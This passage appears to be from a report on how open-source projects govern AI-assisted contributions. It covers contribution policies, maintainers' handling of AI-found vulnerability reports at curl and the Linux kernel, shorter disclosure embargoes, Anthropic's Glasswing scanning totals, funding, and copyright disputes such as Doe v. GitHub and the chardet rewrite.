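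Manita and Amari compared the AI policies of six organisations. They scored each from 0 to 5 on disclosure, responsibility, human oversight, licensing, enforcement and protection of maintainers' time.

| Organisation | Total out of 30 | Protection of maintainers' time |
|---|---|---|
| LLVM | 20 | 2 |
| matplotlib | 18 | 2 |
| OpenInfra | 18 | 0 |
| SymPy | 12 | 1 |
| Apache | 10 | 0 |
| Linux Foundation | 7 | 0 |

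The totals are rough. LLVM got full marks for oversight because Manita and Amari think its contributors must answer questions without consulting the AI, but the policy they quote only requires contributors to be able to answer. Apache and the Linux Foundation score low partly because they publish legal guidance and leave review to their projects. Manita also wrote the amendment that SymPy declined, so he isn't a neutral judge of that gap. The last column is more useful because it doesn't depend on fine distinctions. As of 7 May 2026, none of the six had a mechanism to limit the work reaching reviewers, such as a cap on submissions, and GitHub's cap came six weeks later.

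*Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a policy file that software can read. In this file, a project lists which parts of its code are risky, what evidence each kind of change needs and what a person must confirm. The contributor's agent assembles the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and the maintainer sees what is missing before starting a review. None of the 50 GitHub projects audited for the paper had a comparable system.

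In a test of the idea, 15 reviewers identified the correct risk label in 37 of 38 cases with the new materials and in 15 of 37 without them. In a separate test, 15 contributors completed 45 tasks, and 41 of the resulting evidence packages passed a strict format check. The materials were designed to make the project's risk rules visible, so the reviewers' result is less impressive than it looks. Neither test measured whether maintainers accepted better code or saved time over months. The file would mostly help contributors who want to follow the rules but find them confusing, and a careless contributor's agent could produce evidence as unreliable as its patch.

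### Maintainers who say AI contributions have improved

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal programs. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026), he estimates that AI plays some part in about 80 percent of the pull requests he receives. He writes that the early AI fixes treated symptoms and weren't worth merging, but that they have become roughly right over the past year. He is grateful that users who once only reported a bug now send a patch with the report.

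De Icaza has also changed how he reviews. Before reading a patch closely, he runs automated reviews with models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which regularly find design flaws that would take him hours to trace. This appears to be common, since three in four maintainers in the Linux Foundation's survey use AI to help vet submissions. He pays for the models himself, which not every volunteer can afford, and he concedes that his approach is harder to scale where a few maintainers are already overstretched.

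He objects to rules based on how someone wrote the code. He offered a small, tested fix to Godot, a game engine, and disclosed that he had used AI. Godot rejected it under its guidelines. His team has 60 to 80 further improvements in its own copy and can easily keep them there. He argues that such rules punish people who disclose their use of AI and encourage others not to mention it.

This is a good argument against combining a disclosure rule with a ban, because honest contributors then bear most of the burden. Deno, a system for running JavaScript, avoids the problem because it doesn't penalize AI use but rejects pull requests that it suspects of hiding it. De Icaza's case is weaker against Godot's caution itself. He is an experienced programmer, but a reviewer who doesn't know him would need time to find that out. Exemptions for trusted people would help, and Robles and German found them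 in five of their 209 projects, including the terminal program Ghostty.

Better code would not remove every objection to AI-written contributions. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) describes a discussion among 15 maintainers at EuroPython. The organisers had expected to hear about review time, but the maintainers kept returning to the loss of human contact. Many had enjoyed teaching newcomers and now often couldn't tell whether they were talking to one. One maintainer told a contributor that a text looked AI-written, and the contributor replied that they had written it themselves the night before. Such mistakes will probably become more common as models write better, which is another reason not to rely on reviewers to recognise AI output.

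### Whether the rules were timely and enforceable

Apache responded to AI-written code seven months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Gentoo after about 17 months and Debian after 45. But careless AI submissions became common only in the second half of 2025, and projects then moved much faster. A SymPy developer raised the problem on 26 October 2025, and a colleague had drafted a policy 80 days later. Hora and colleagues found 92 separate AI policy files in 10,000 popular projects, 84 of them from 2026. Most projects waited until bad submissions were taking up their time, and then decided within months.

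The rules spread less well. Hora and colleagues found an AI policy in only 245 of the 2,000 most popular projects. In the Linux Foundation's survey, about a third of projects formally allowed AI-assisted work and a tenth banned it, while the rest had no finished policy. Some projects without a policy may not have needed one because they had no trouble with AI.

Bans and disclosure rules don't work well when contributors keep quiet about using AI. Maintainers can ask questions to test whether contributors understand their work, but this takes up the time the rule was meant to save. De Icaza describes people who paste a reviewer's comments into a chatbot and paste the answer back. Automated checks take less of maintainers' time, but they check only mechanical conditions, such as whether the tests pass.

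Practitioners seem to prefer conditions they can check. Afroz and colleagues asked 229 of them which measures they would probably adopt. Tighter automated checks came first at 73 percent, while 71 percent chose closing suspicious submissions without review and 63 percent chose compulsory disclosure. Only 39 percent favoured verifying people's identity or requiring an existing member to endorse them. Yet this measure would do the most to make strangers accountable, because it would give them something to lose. Ghostty requires someone to vouch for new contributors and keeps a public list of people who submitted bad AI work, which other projects may use. A newcomer whom a maintainer wrongly lists could suffer for it in several projects.

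By September 2026, projects had revised 51 percent of the 92 policy files, although most were less than nine months old. The median length of the revised files rose from 45 lines to 50. When developers explained a change to an AI policy, they had most often tightened quality checks or clarified disclosure.

The details tied to particular tools went out of date first, whereas the demand that a person answer for the work doesn't go out of date in the same way. The Linux kernel required contributors to name the model they had used, then dropped the requirement because it gave proprietary software companies free advertising. Zorz was still describing the old rule in October.

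It is less clear that demanding human accountability reduces review work. The number of labeled pull requests stayed level from May to July 2026, while projects were still adopting and tightening their rules. The number might have risen without those rules, or maintainers might have become quicker to apply the label. None of these studies compares review hours before and after a project adopted its policy.

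## Shared security repair: whether volunteers can fix flaws as fast as AI finds them

A maintainer can close a careless pull request unread, but a report of a security flaw may be true, and ignoring a true one leaves users exposed. Open-source projects deal with such reports under a norm of shared security repair. Whoever finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it, and they publish the fix for everyone. Most large projects follow a procedure called coordinated disclosure:

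1. The finder reports the flaw privately to the maintainers.
2. Both sides keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo.
3. The maintainers write and test a fix.
4. They publish the fix and an advisory, usually with a CVE number, which is a public identifier for the flaw.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual timetable for disclosing a flaw. The finder publishes the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if that is sooner, so that users have time to install the patch.

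An embargo protects users only if attackers don't find the same flaw in the meantime. If the chance that someone else finds it in any given week is *r*, the chance that it stays secret for *w* weeks is (1 − *r*)ʷ. When *r* is 1 percent, 88 percent of flaws stay secret through a 13-week embargo. When *r* is 10 percent, only 25 percent do. The project also needs enough maintainers to read the reports and write the fixes before the deadline. If nobody is working on a fix, the embargo only delays warning users.

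### Heartbleed, Log4Shell and xz

Three emergencies before the current wave of AI reports show how quickly people repaired code and how quickly funding followed. A Google engineer reported the Heartbleed flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April 2014, and a Finnish company found it independently within days. OpenSSL published a fix on 7 April. The project had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations, and only one developer worked on it full time. Seventeen days after the fix, the Linux Foundation announced a fund to which large technology companies each promised $100,000 a year for three years. The fund paid for developers and an audit at OpenSSL but reached only a few projects.

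On 24 November 2021, an Alibaba employee reported the Log4Shell flaw to the volunteers who maintained Log4j, a widely used Java library for recording what a program does. Attackers were exploiting it by 1 December, eight days before the details spread publicly. The maintainers released a fix on 10 December, 16 days after the report, and needed three more releases that month to complete the repair. In May 2022, industry groups presented a plan to spend about $150 million over two years on open-source security, and companies had pledged about $30 million of it. The plan couldn't fix the old copies of Log4j in many products, and a US government review board expected some of those copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

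Someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor in xz, a compression tool with one tired volunteer maintainer, after contributing to the project for more than two years and gaining the authority to publish releases. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024. On 29 March, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund described it on a public mailing list after noticing that remote logins were taking half a second too long. He had good reason not to report it privately to the project, since one of its maintainers had planted it. Linux distributions quickly withdrew the affected versions. But many other projects still depend on one overworked person, who may accept a stranger's help in the same way.

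In all three cases, people fixed or withdrew the code within weeks of learning of the problem. Funding took weeks or months, and users took much longer to install the fixes. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, estimated that the average time attackers took to exploit a flaw after its patch was released fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Each of the three emergencies concerned a single project, so experts everywhere could concentrate on it. AI has instead left many projects, all at the same time, with more reports than they can handle.

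### Poor reports, then good ones, at curl

The clearest record of this change comes from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl almost thirty years ago and has worked on it full time since 2019. For years, curl paid a bounty to anyone who reported a real vulnerability. People then began asking language models for vulnerabilities and submitting whatever came back. Stenberg wrote that each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each. A worthless report could take the team from an hour and a half to twelve hours of work in total.

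According to LWN, Stenberg first added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. People he banned could return the next day with a new account. Public shaming helped a little. At the end of January 2026, curl ended the bounty and moved its reports to GitHub. Stenberg (2026) calls the move to GitHub a mistake in *curl security moves again*. From 1 March the team again took reports through HackerOne, a service for handling them, but without paying rewards.

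Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that the poor reports then almost disappeared. Reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025, nearly all written with AI, and the team confirmed 15 to 16 percent of them as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as before AI. Many others identified ordinary bugs. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) counted seven reports in one week that April, of which the team confirmed one.

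Ending the bounty probably removed some of the incentive to send nonsense, but it can't explain the whole improvement. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, told Stenberg they saw the same trend. Reports to the Linux kernel's security list first rose from two or three a week to about ten a week, mostly because of AI slop. In early 2026 they reached five to ten a day, and most were correct. Willy Tarreau, a kernel developer quoted in Willison (2026), says the list had to bring in more maintainers. Better models are the most likely common cause.

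Good reports are harder to deal with because the team can't dismiss them. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* that he was receiving more than one a day by late May. By his earlier estimate of the work per report, seven a week would take the team between 10 and 84 hours, and each confirmed flaw also needs a patch and an advisory. He wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

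| curl release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities fixed |
|---|---|
| 8.21.0, 24 June | 18, then a record |
| 8.22.0, early September | 9 |
| 8.23.0, 14 October | 22 |

SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that none of the 18 flaws in the June release was worse than medium severity, though one had been in curl for 25 years. The September figure is low partly because the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) calls the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, though he did not yet know whether attackers had benefited from it.

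On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported a more serious flaw, which could in rare conditions let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle by two weeks, so the fix came out 29 days after the report. curl has therefore kept up so far, but this has put a heavy burden on a few people. Many projects have nobody who works on them full time.

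### What Anthropic's scans found

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing in April 2026. It gave about 50 partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Outside security firms check many of the findings before maintainers receive them. Anthropic sends others directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals, which also cover its other models.

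| Running total | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Of those, checked by people first | 467 | 1,862 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94 percent as real. That rate overstates how useful the findings are to maintainers, because it includes duplicates and flaws they won't fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Claude also rated flaws as more severe than maintainers did, putting 91.5 percent of the findings rated by both in the two highest severity classes, compared with 51.3 percent for maintainers (Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

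curl's results are less impressive still. In May, Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, and the security team agreed with one. OpenAI's Codex Security and two other AI tools had already led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl, so the easiest flaws were gone, but Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent 45 more. According to Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not even bugs and one was completely wrong. The serious flaw that Anthropic reported in September counts against his earlier verdict, though. A tool that mostly finds trivial problems may still be worth running if it occasionally finds one like that.

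Some critics distrust the totals. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, thought there was "something fishy" about a programme that found so many flaws but had so few patched, and he objected that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity found that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches when its detailed ledger showed only 202. He also doubts the share of valid findings, because more entries had been withdrawn or marked as duplicates than fixed. This is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new one. The totals are good enough only for a rough calculation.

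### How the backlog grows

If *a* valid reports arrive each week and maintainers fix *f* of them, a backlog of *B*₀ reports becomes *B*₀ + (*a* − *f*)*t* after *t* weeks. Anthropic's totals give a cautious estimate of both rates.

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports that people had checked rose by 1,395, or about 60 a week, while the number of patches rose by 532, or about 23 a week. Even if every patch resolved one of those reports, the backlog of checked reports grew by about 37 a week, which at that rate would add more than 1,900 in a year. Maintainers would have to fix flaws 2.6 times as fast to stop the backlog growing.

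The number of reports without a known patch, including unchecked ones, rose from 1,499 to 4,458. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to clear them, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

The age of the reports no longer explains the small number of patches, though Anthropic gave it as one reason in May, when many reports were less than 90 days old. By November, the 1,596 reports it had sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, fewer than 40 percent of them would have been fixed. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers publish without an advisory, but even if it had missed one for every patch it counted, the backlog of checked reports would still have grown by about 14 a week.

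The calculation probably overstates the danger more than it overstates the work. A maintainer may decide that a real bug harms nobody and leave it unfixed, as curl's maintainers increasingly do with bugs that arise only from strange combinations of options no program uses, and the report then stays in the total forever. But the total also leaves out flaws that other researchers find, and more than 4,000 findings, some of them duplicates, that the outside firms had confirmed but not reported. Anthropic says that several maintainers have asked it to slow down.

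The public evidence of a flood is more mixed. In June 2026, the moderator of oss-security, a public mailing list about open-source security, pointed out that its traffic was still below its pre-AI peak (quoted in Wheeler, 2026). People mostly post flaws there when they are ready to announce them, so a growing private backlog would not show up on the list.

Anthropic reports that maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos found, but that average can't include flaws that nobody has patched. GNOME (2026), a project that makes desktop software for Linux, says its maintainers either fix a reported flaw within about one to three weeks or don't fix it at all. A model that writes patches faster would help with the unfixed flaws only if somebody is there to review and release the patches.

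### Shorter embargoes and public reports

Maintainers have changed the disclosure norm much faster than they have reduced the backlog. On 28 April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates security reports for several large projects, opened a debate on oss-security. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026) described a seemingly endless deluge of reports from people using language models. Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could repeat an AI-assisted discovery, and therefore to abandon embargoes for such flaws. His projects already limited secrecy to 90 days, but he said that managing so many reports in private was straining their procedures. A participant quoted by Bachmeyer called publication absurd because it would put maintainers under time pressure and help attackers.

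Alan Coopersmith of Oracle replied that other overloaded maintainers seemed to agree with Stanley, and listed the Linux kernel and three programs that run the internet's domain name system. On 3 May, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, had proposed requiring AI-assisted reports to the kernel to be short and factual and to include a tested way to reproduce the flaw. Torvalds wanted to go further and suggested a rule that any security bug found by AI is public, in a message quoted by Peisach (2026) in *Documentation*. The kernel's documentation maintainer told Tarreau on 12 May that he had applied the revised text. Five days later, Torvalds called the private list "almost entirely unmanageable" because people kept finding the same flaws with the same tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*.

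| Project | New rule | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | Reporters treat flaws found with AI as public, but give the code that triggers them only to maintainers who ask | May 2026 |
| GNOME | Details become public after 30 days instead of 90, however the reporter found the flaw | 1 August 2026 |
| curl | Flaws of low or medium severity go straight to the public issue tracker, and worse ones stay private | 26 October 2026 |

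The kernel project adopted its rule about four and a half months after the flood began and nine days after Tarreau proposed it. That was faster than Torvalds's sign-off rule, which came 14 months after SCO's lawsuit.

Whether the new rules make users safer depends on how many attackers already know about the flaws. The best evidence for the kernel's rule comes from the Linux kernel's *Security bugs*, which says that several researchers often report the same AI-found flaw on the same day. When that happens, *r* in the earlier formula is so high that secrecy achieves little. But duplicates show only what honest researchers with similar tools find. The kernel's rule makes no exception for flaws that took an unreleased model or an expensive search to find, even though attackers may well not know about them.

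That rule also depends on reporters admitting they used AI, which curl's reporters soon stopped doing. GNOME avoids the problem by applying one deadline to everyone. curl sorts reports by severity and keeps the worst flaws secret. Stenberg says over 90 percent of submissions quickly turn out to be less than high severity. He accepts that publishing these gives attackers slightly more time, but he hopes outsiders will help assess reports and check fixes before a release.

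Publishing a fix has always given attackers a clue to the flaw, as Epoch AI's Firefox exploits demonstrated. A short embargo after the fix can still help distributions prepare. The Linux kernel project allows embargoes of up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. A private list shared by Linux distributions has a 14-day limit, and Openwall's records show that some embargoes in early 2026 lasted between 12 and just over 14 days.

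Changing a deadline doesn't add people to handle security reports. The GNOME contributor who announced the 30-day limit had tracked GNOME's security reports since November 2020 and was tired of the work. They planned to stop taking on new reports on 1 November 2026, and in July nobody else was doing the job.

### AI-written fixes and the people who pay

One reply is that the models that find flaws can also fix them, and the strongest evidence for this comes from companies with paid staff. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Anthropic says that in the three weeks after it released a commercial tool for scanning and patching, business customers used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities, or about 700 a week, compared with 23 a week for the flaws it reported to open-source projects. The two counts cover different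 code and probably different standards, but the difference is too large to blame on the models. Anthropic's explanation is that companies were fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually need volunteers and coordination.

Stenberg says researchers also run AI tools on each new curl release to find mistakes in the latest fixes, and curl uses AI reviewers alongside human ones to catch bugs before merging new code. A few of the patches proposed in Anthropic's November batch were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. The one completely wrong report recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Someone who knows curl has to catch such errors. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg wrote about the batch.

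The number of old flaws is finite, so reports of them might eventually decline. Stenberg mentions the idea that AI scanning will plateau within a few years, as earlier automated testing did, though developers keep adding flaws with new code and the tools keep improving. If scanning does plateau, projects will need extra help for only a few years, which is easier to fund than permanent support.

In March 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others gave $12.5 million to two of the Linux Foundation's security programmes, according to Techzine's *Linux Foundation receives $12.5 million for open source security*. If the programmes divided it equally among the 680 projects to which Anthropic has reported flaws, each would get about $18,000, enough to pay an experienced engineer for a month or two. GitHub's fund gives each project it selects $10,000, along with computing credits and training,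 according to GitHub's *Investing in the people shaping open source and securing the future together*.

Much of the other help pays for AI use. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic donated $4 million directly, then set aside $35 million in credits for its own models to support organisations that help maintainers. Volunteers can use credits to write and test patches, but not as income. Credits can also be used for more scanning, which adds to the queue of findings. *Security scanning at Foundation scale* (2026) describes how the Apache Software Foundation used Mythos 5 to scan 230 of its repositories in three days that August, then had to pass the findings to the volunteers who own the code.

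The Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites on 25 June, with support from AI laboratories, banks and technology companies, to supply people to help maintainers. According to Techzine, a shared response team will give maintainers one point of contact, so that dozens of companies don't analyse the same program and send separate reports. Some developers suspect Akrites of seeking control. On oss-security, Eli Schwartz of Gentoo said he had heard that it would publish its own fixed version as "maintainer of last resort" if a project was too slow. David Wheeler replied that, according to the announcement, fixes go back to the original project. The offer is most useful to projects where nobody answers reports, but these are also the least able to check an outsider's patch, and the xz backdoor gave them reason to be careful about who helps.

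Companies that use the software have the most obvious reason to pay for its repair, but may not do so until something goes wrong. Before the July pause, Stenberg promised that customers with support contracts could still reach the team. No new company signed up for one, even though he estimates that curl has some thirty billion installations.

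## Reciprocity and legal backing: whether copyright and new laws still support the norms

Because curl has a permissive licence, the companies that run it on billions of devices owe its maintainers little more than a copyright notice. Many programmers expect these companies to share something in return, and copyleft licences turn part of this norm of reciprocity into a legal duty. The duty rests on copyright, which protects a program as soon as someone writes it down, so others need the owner's permission to copy it. Anyone who breaks the conditions of that permission may be infringing copyright, as in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*.

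AI can interfere with the use of copyright to enforce open-source licences in several ways. A model may write code that no person owns, so nobody can attach conditions to it. Courts may decide that training on a program needs no permission, which would make the program's licence irrelevant to training. A model can also write a new program that does the same job as an old one. Copyright protects a program's text and structure but not its function, so the new program may not need permission from the old program's owner.

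### Training on licensed code

Open-source licences let people copy code, and the GPL attaches its main conditions to distribution. A company can therefore probably train a model privately on GPL programs without breaking the licence. It is harder to say whether the company distributes a copy of those programs when it publishes the model or sells code the model generates.

*GPL2 kernel source as an MIT-licensed model* criticises a draft of the Open Source AI Definition with an extreme example. The developer mjbommar built a tiny model, with 5 million parameters, that had memorised the source code of version 1.0 of the Linux kernel and could print it out. The kernel is under the GPL, but the model carried the MIT licence and complied with the draft. The example shows that weights can amount to a copy, but not what the weights of large models contain, because those models memorise a much smaller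 share of their training data.

In November 2025, two European courts differed on whether an AI model contains copies of the works it was trained on. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that the models could reproduce. The High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because its weights did not store the training images.

American court cases have mostly been about fair use, a defence that lets people copy protected work without permission for some purposes. In June 2025, two California judges accepted this defence from companies that had trained models on books, but one judge did not accept it for the pirated copies that Anthropic had kept. The authors who lost to Meta asked for permission to appeal because courts had already disagreed, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*.

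The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a search tool on headnotes from the legal database Westlaw, which are short summaries of points of law. On 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that copyright protects the headnotes and that Ross's use was not fair. The trial judge, Bibas (2025), had revised his own earlier opinion in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, which suggests how unsettled the question is.

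Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The rule matters to programmers because many short pieces of code have only a few sensible forms. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, expects the court's reasoning to extend to generative AI cases. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed Ross was not a generative AI case. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, also pointed out before the hearing that Ross's tool competed more directly with the work it copied than most language models do.

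### The GitHub Copilot case

GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers, was trained on public GitHub projects. Two anonymous developers filed the original complaint about it in November 2022, according to Levi, Ghaemmaghami and Morgan (2024), in *Motion To Dismiss Ruling Provides Further Insight*. The plaintiffs alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word, without the notices their licences required. After two rounds of dismissals, three claims remained: two for breach of contract and one under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids people to remove an author's name or copyright notice from a work.

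On 16 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit rejected the claim about notices. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Judge Miller (2026) reasoned that Copilot creates new works that never had notices, rather than stripping them from an existing copy. The court declined to consider a separate theory about training inputs because the programmers had forfeited it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had filed a brief against the claim. In the group's article *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, Mullin (2026) called the ruling a big win for programmers because it kept a narrow statute from becoming a new source of liability.

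The court did not decide whether near-verbatim output infringes copyright, because none of the three remaining claims was for ordinary copyright infringement. But its ruling leaves developers with one fewer way to insist on credit, and a contract claim over software given away free may bring almost no damages. It took 46 months to get an appeals ruling on this one point, and millions of programmers had adopted such tools by then.

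### Crawlers that overload project servers

AI companies also collect training data in ways that cost projects money. Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for open-source software, reported that one crawler, a program that copies web pages automatically, downloaded 73 terabytes in May 2024, which cost the site more than $5,000. In March 2025 Drew DeVault, who runs the code-hosting site SourceHut, wrote that he was spending between 20 and 100 percent of his time each week fending off crawlers.

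Copyright gives these projects little help, because their licences invite people to copy the code and the harm comes from the number of requests. By convention, websites use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that crawlers should avoid, but a crawler can ignore it. Several projects therefore turned to a technical control called Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso released in January 2025. It makes a visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before it can load a page. When GNOME installed Anubis, its server received about 81,000 requests in two and a half hours, and only 3 percent of them passed. Some of the rest may have come from other kinds of bots, but the load on the server still fell. Projects adopted Anubis within weeks, without a court ruling or a change to their licences.

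### Code that nobody may own

In January 2025, the US Copyright Office advised that a person who only writes prompts does not control the output enough to be its author. People can still hold copyright in the parts they write themselves and in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of a model's output. In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed that copyright requires a human author.

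This matters more to copyleft than to permissive licences. Readers who commented on *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) pointed out that someone who chooses the MIT licence gives up almost all their rights anyway, so they have little reason to worry if the code is in the public domain. A copyleft author needs to own the copyright to enforce the licence's condition.

Suppose a model wrote 9,000 of a GPL program's 10,000 lines from short prompts. A company might be free to put those 9,000 lines in a closed product, as long as it did not also copy a human author's arrangement of them, but it would first have to identify them. Labels such as the Linux kernel's "Assisted-by" show reviewers where to look more carefully, but they could also help a company find code it can take without conditions. Contributors who substantially rewrite a model's output would strengthen the project's claim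 to own the code.

### The chardet dispute

Many Python programs use chardet, a library that works out which character set a text uses. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a weaker form of the GPL that lets closed-source programs use a library but keeps the library under copyleft. He left the public internet in 2011. According to Willison, Dan Blanchard has made every release since July 2012. Blanchard had wanted to change the licence for years, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. In 2021 he wrote that he could not change it, because the code was derived from an LGPL program.

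In early March 2026, Blanchard released version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence. He had rewritten the library with Anthropic's Claude and kept its name and public interface, so that users could replace the old version without changing their own programs. Pilgrim returned to object, arguing that anyone who modifies LGPL code must keep the licence, and that the maintainers had seen too much of the old code to call their version independent. He wrote that using "a fancy code generator" gave them no additional rights.

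Pilgrim was comparing the rewrite to a clean-room process, in which one team describes what a program does and a second team, which has never seen the code, writes a new version from the description. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only a way to produce independent code. He said he had started in an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL or GPL code, then reviewed and tested every piece. A comparison tool showed almost no similarity between the old and new versions.

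Several facts weaken Blanchard's defence. Willison noticed that Claude had read the old source at one point, and its training data surely included earlier versions of chardet. Low similarity is also weaker evidence than it looks. Corbet observes that a translation into another language, such as Lisp, would also score low, yet most people would still call it derived from the original. Chardet's history supports Corbet's point, since the lawyer Meeker explains in *The Chardet Controversy* that it began as a Python version of Mozilla's detection library and carried over that library's licence.

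But a copyright owner generally has to show that protected expression from the old work survives in the new one, and exposure to the old code does not prove that. Richard Fontana, who co-wrote LGPLv3, therefore saw no reason to require the LGPL for the new version. In a 27 March comment quoted by Willison (2026), he added that, as far as he knew, nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified any such material. A message on Fedora's legal mailing list (2026) took the same view but questioned the MIT licence itself, since code that came almost entirely from a model may have no owner.

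The new version's performance also suggests that Claude used a different method. According to release notes cited by one of Corbet's readers, the new version was 30 times faster, and its accuracy on the project's tests rose from 88.2 to 98.1 percent. A mere translation would be unlikely to improve that much. A court would still need to compare the structure of the two programs, because a tool that matches text may miss structural similarities.

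Blanchard kept the new licence. Corbet expected it to stand unless Pilgrim hired lawyers, which would be expensive and uncertain. He also thought that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had released the same code as a new project, such as "detectchar". If so, much of the anger concerned a norm that copyright does not cover. Under that norm, a maintainer looks after a project's name and users on behalf of the people who built it. Pilgrim thought Blanchard had used the name and user base to undo one of the project's founding conditions.

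### Whether cheap rewriting defeats copyleft

A company that wants to build a closed product on copyleft code can publish its changes or write its own version. It has a financial reason to comply only if

*S* < *R* + *U*

where *S* is what it loses by sharing, *R* is the cost of the rewrite and *U* is the cost of maintaining the new version alone. Suppose sharing would cost a company $200,000 and maintenance $100,000. If a rewrite takes programmers a year and costs $300,000, the company will share. If a model cuts that to $10,000, it will rewrite. If maintenance cost $250,000, though, the company would share even if the rewrite were free.

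Hansen (2026) similarly argues in *LLM based rewrites* that someone who rewrote the Linux kernel with AI would have a gigantic code base and "effectively zero people to work on it". AI may also reduce maintenance costs, but a company would still lose the fixes and hardware support that thousands of kernel developers supply. Copyleft is therefore probably weakest for small libraries that rarely change, like chardet, and strongest for large programs that need constant work.

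A legal ban on rewriting would hurt free software too. Stallman started GNU to replace Unix with software that did the same things, and he escaped the dispute over Gosling's Emacs by rewriting code. Developers can now rewrite proprietary products much faster. *Recreating Adobe* (Guadamuz, October 2026) describes ArtCraft, an open-source suite that recreates seven of Adobe's programs. Its developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly built it with Claude from public specifications and observations of how the originals behave. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it's happening* (2026) predicts the end of copyright for all software. However, open projects are easier to imitate because a model can read their source code, while Adobe keeps its code secret.

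Asahi Linux, which makes Linux run on Apple's newer computers, responded by moving towards copyleft. For years it had put most of its code under the MIT licence so that anyone could reuse it, including developers of the BSD operating systems, but in November 2026 it announced that all its code would move to the GPL. Its statement, quoted in Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026), describes people who published its unfinished work without attribution or rewrote it with language models to hide where it came from.

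The GPL will help Asahi only partly, because a rewrite thorough enough to escape copyright also escapes the GPL. The statement is also wrong to say that the MIT licence allowed all of this, since people who copy substantial parts of MIT code must keep the copyright notice. The move to the GPL should help more against people who copy the code with few alterations, because they will have to publish their source, where others can recognise it. Copies already released under the MIT licence stay under it. Honest users of the old licence also lose something, since OpenBSD relies on Asahi's bootloader, and some BSD supporters have criticised the move.

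Other copyleft supporters have concentrated on how contributors use AI. Software Freedom Conservancy convened a committee in November 2025 after deciding that bans could no longer be the only strategy. The resulting *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, published on 18 June 2026, aims to limit the damage that proprietary AI systems do to free software. It is advice, so it cannot establish the ownership that copyleft needs. One developer, writing on blog.liw.fi, found its 14 recommendations better than expected but still disappointing.

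### The Cyber Resilience Act and open-source stewards

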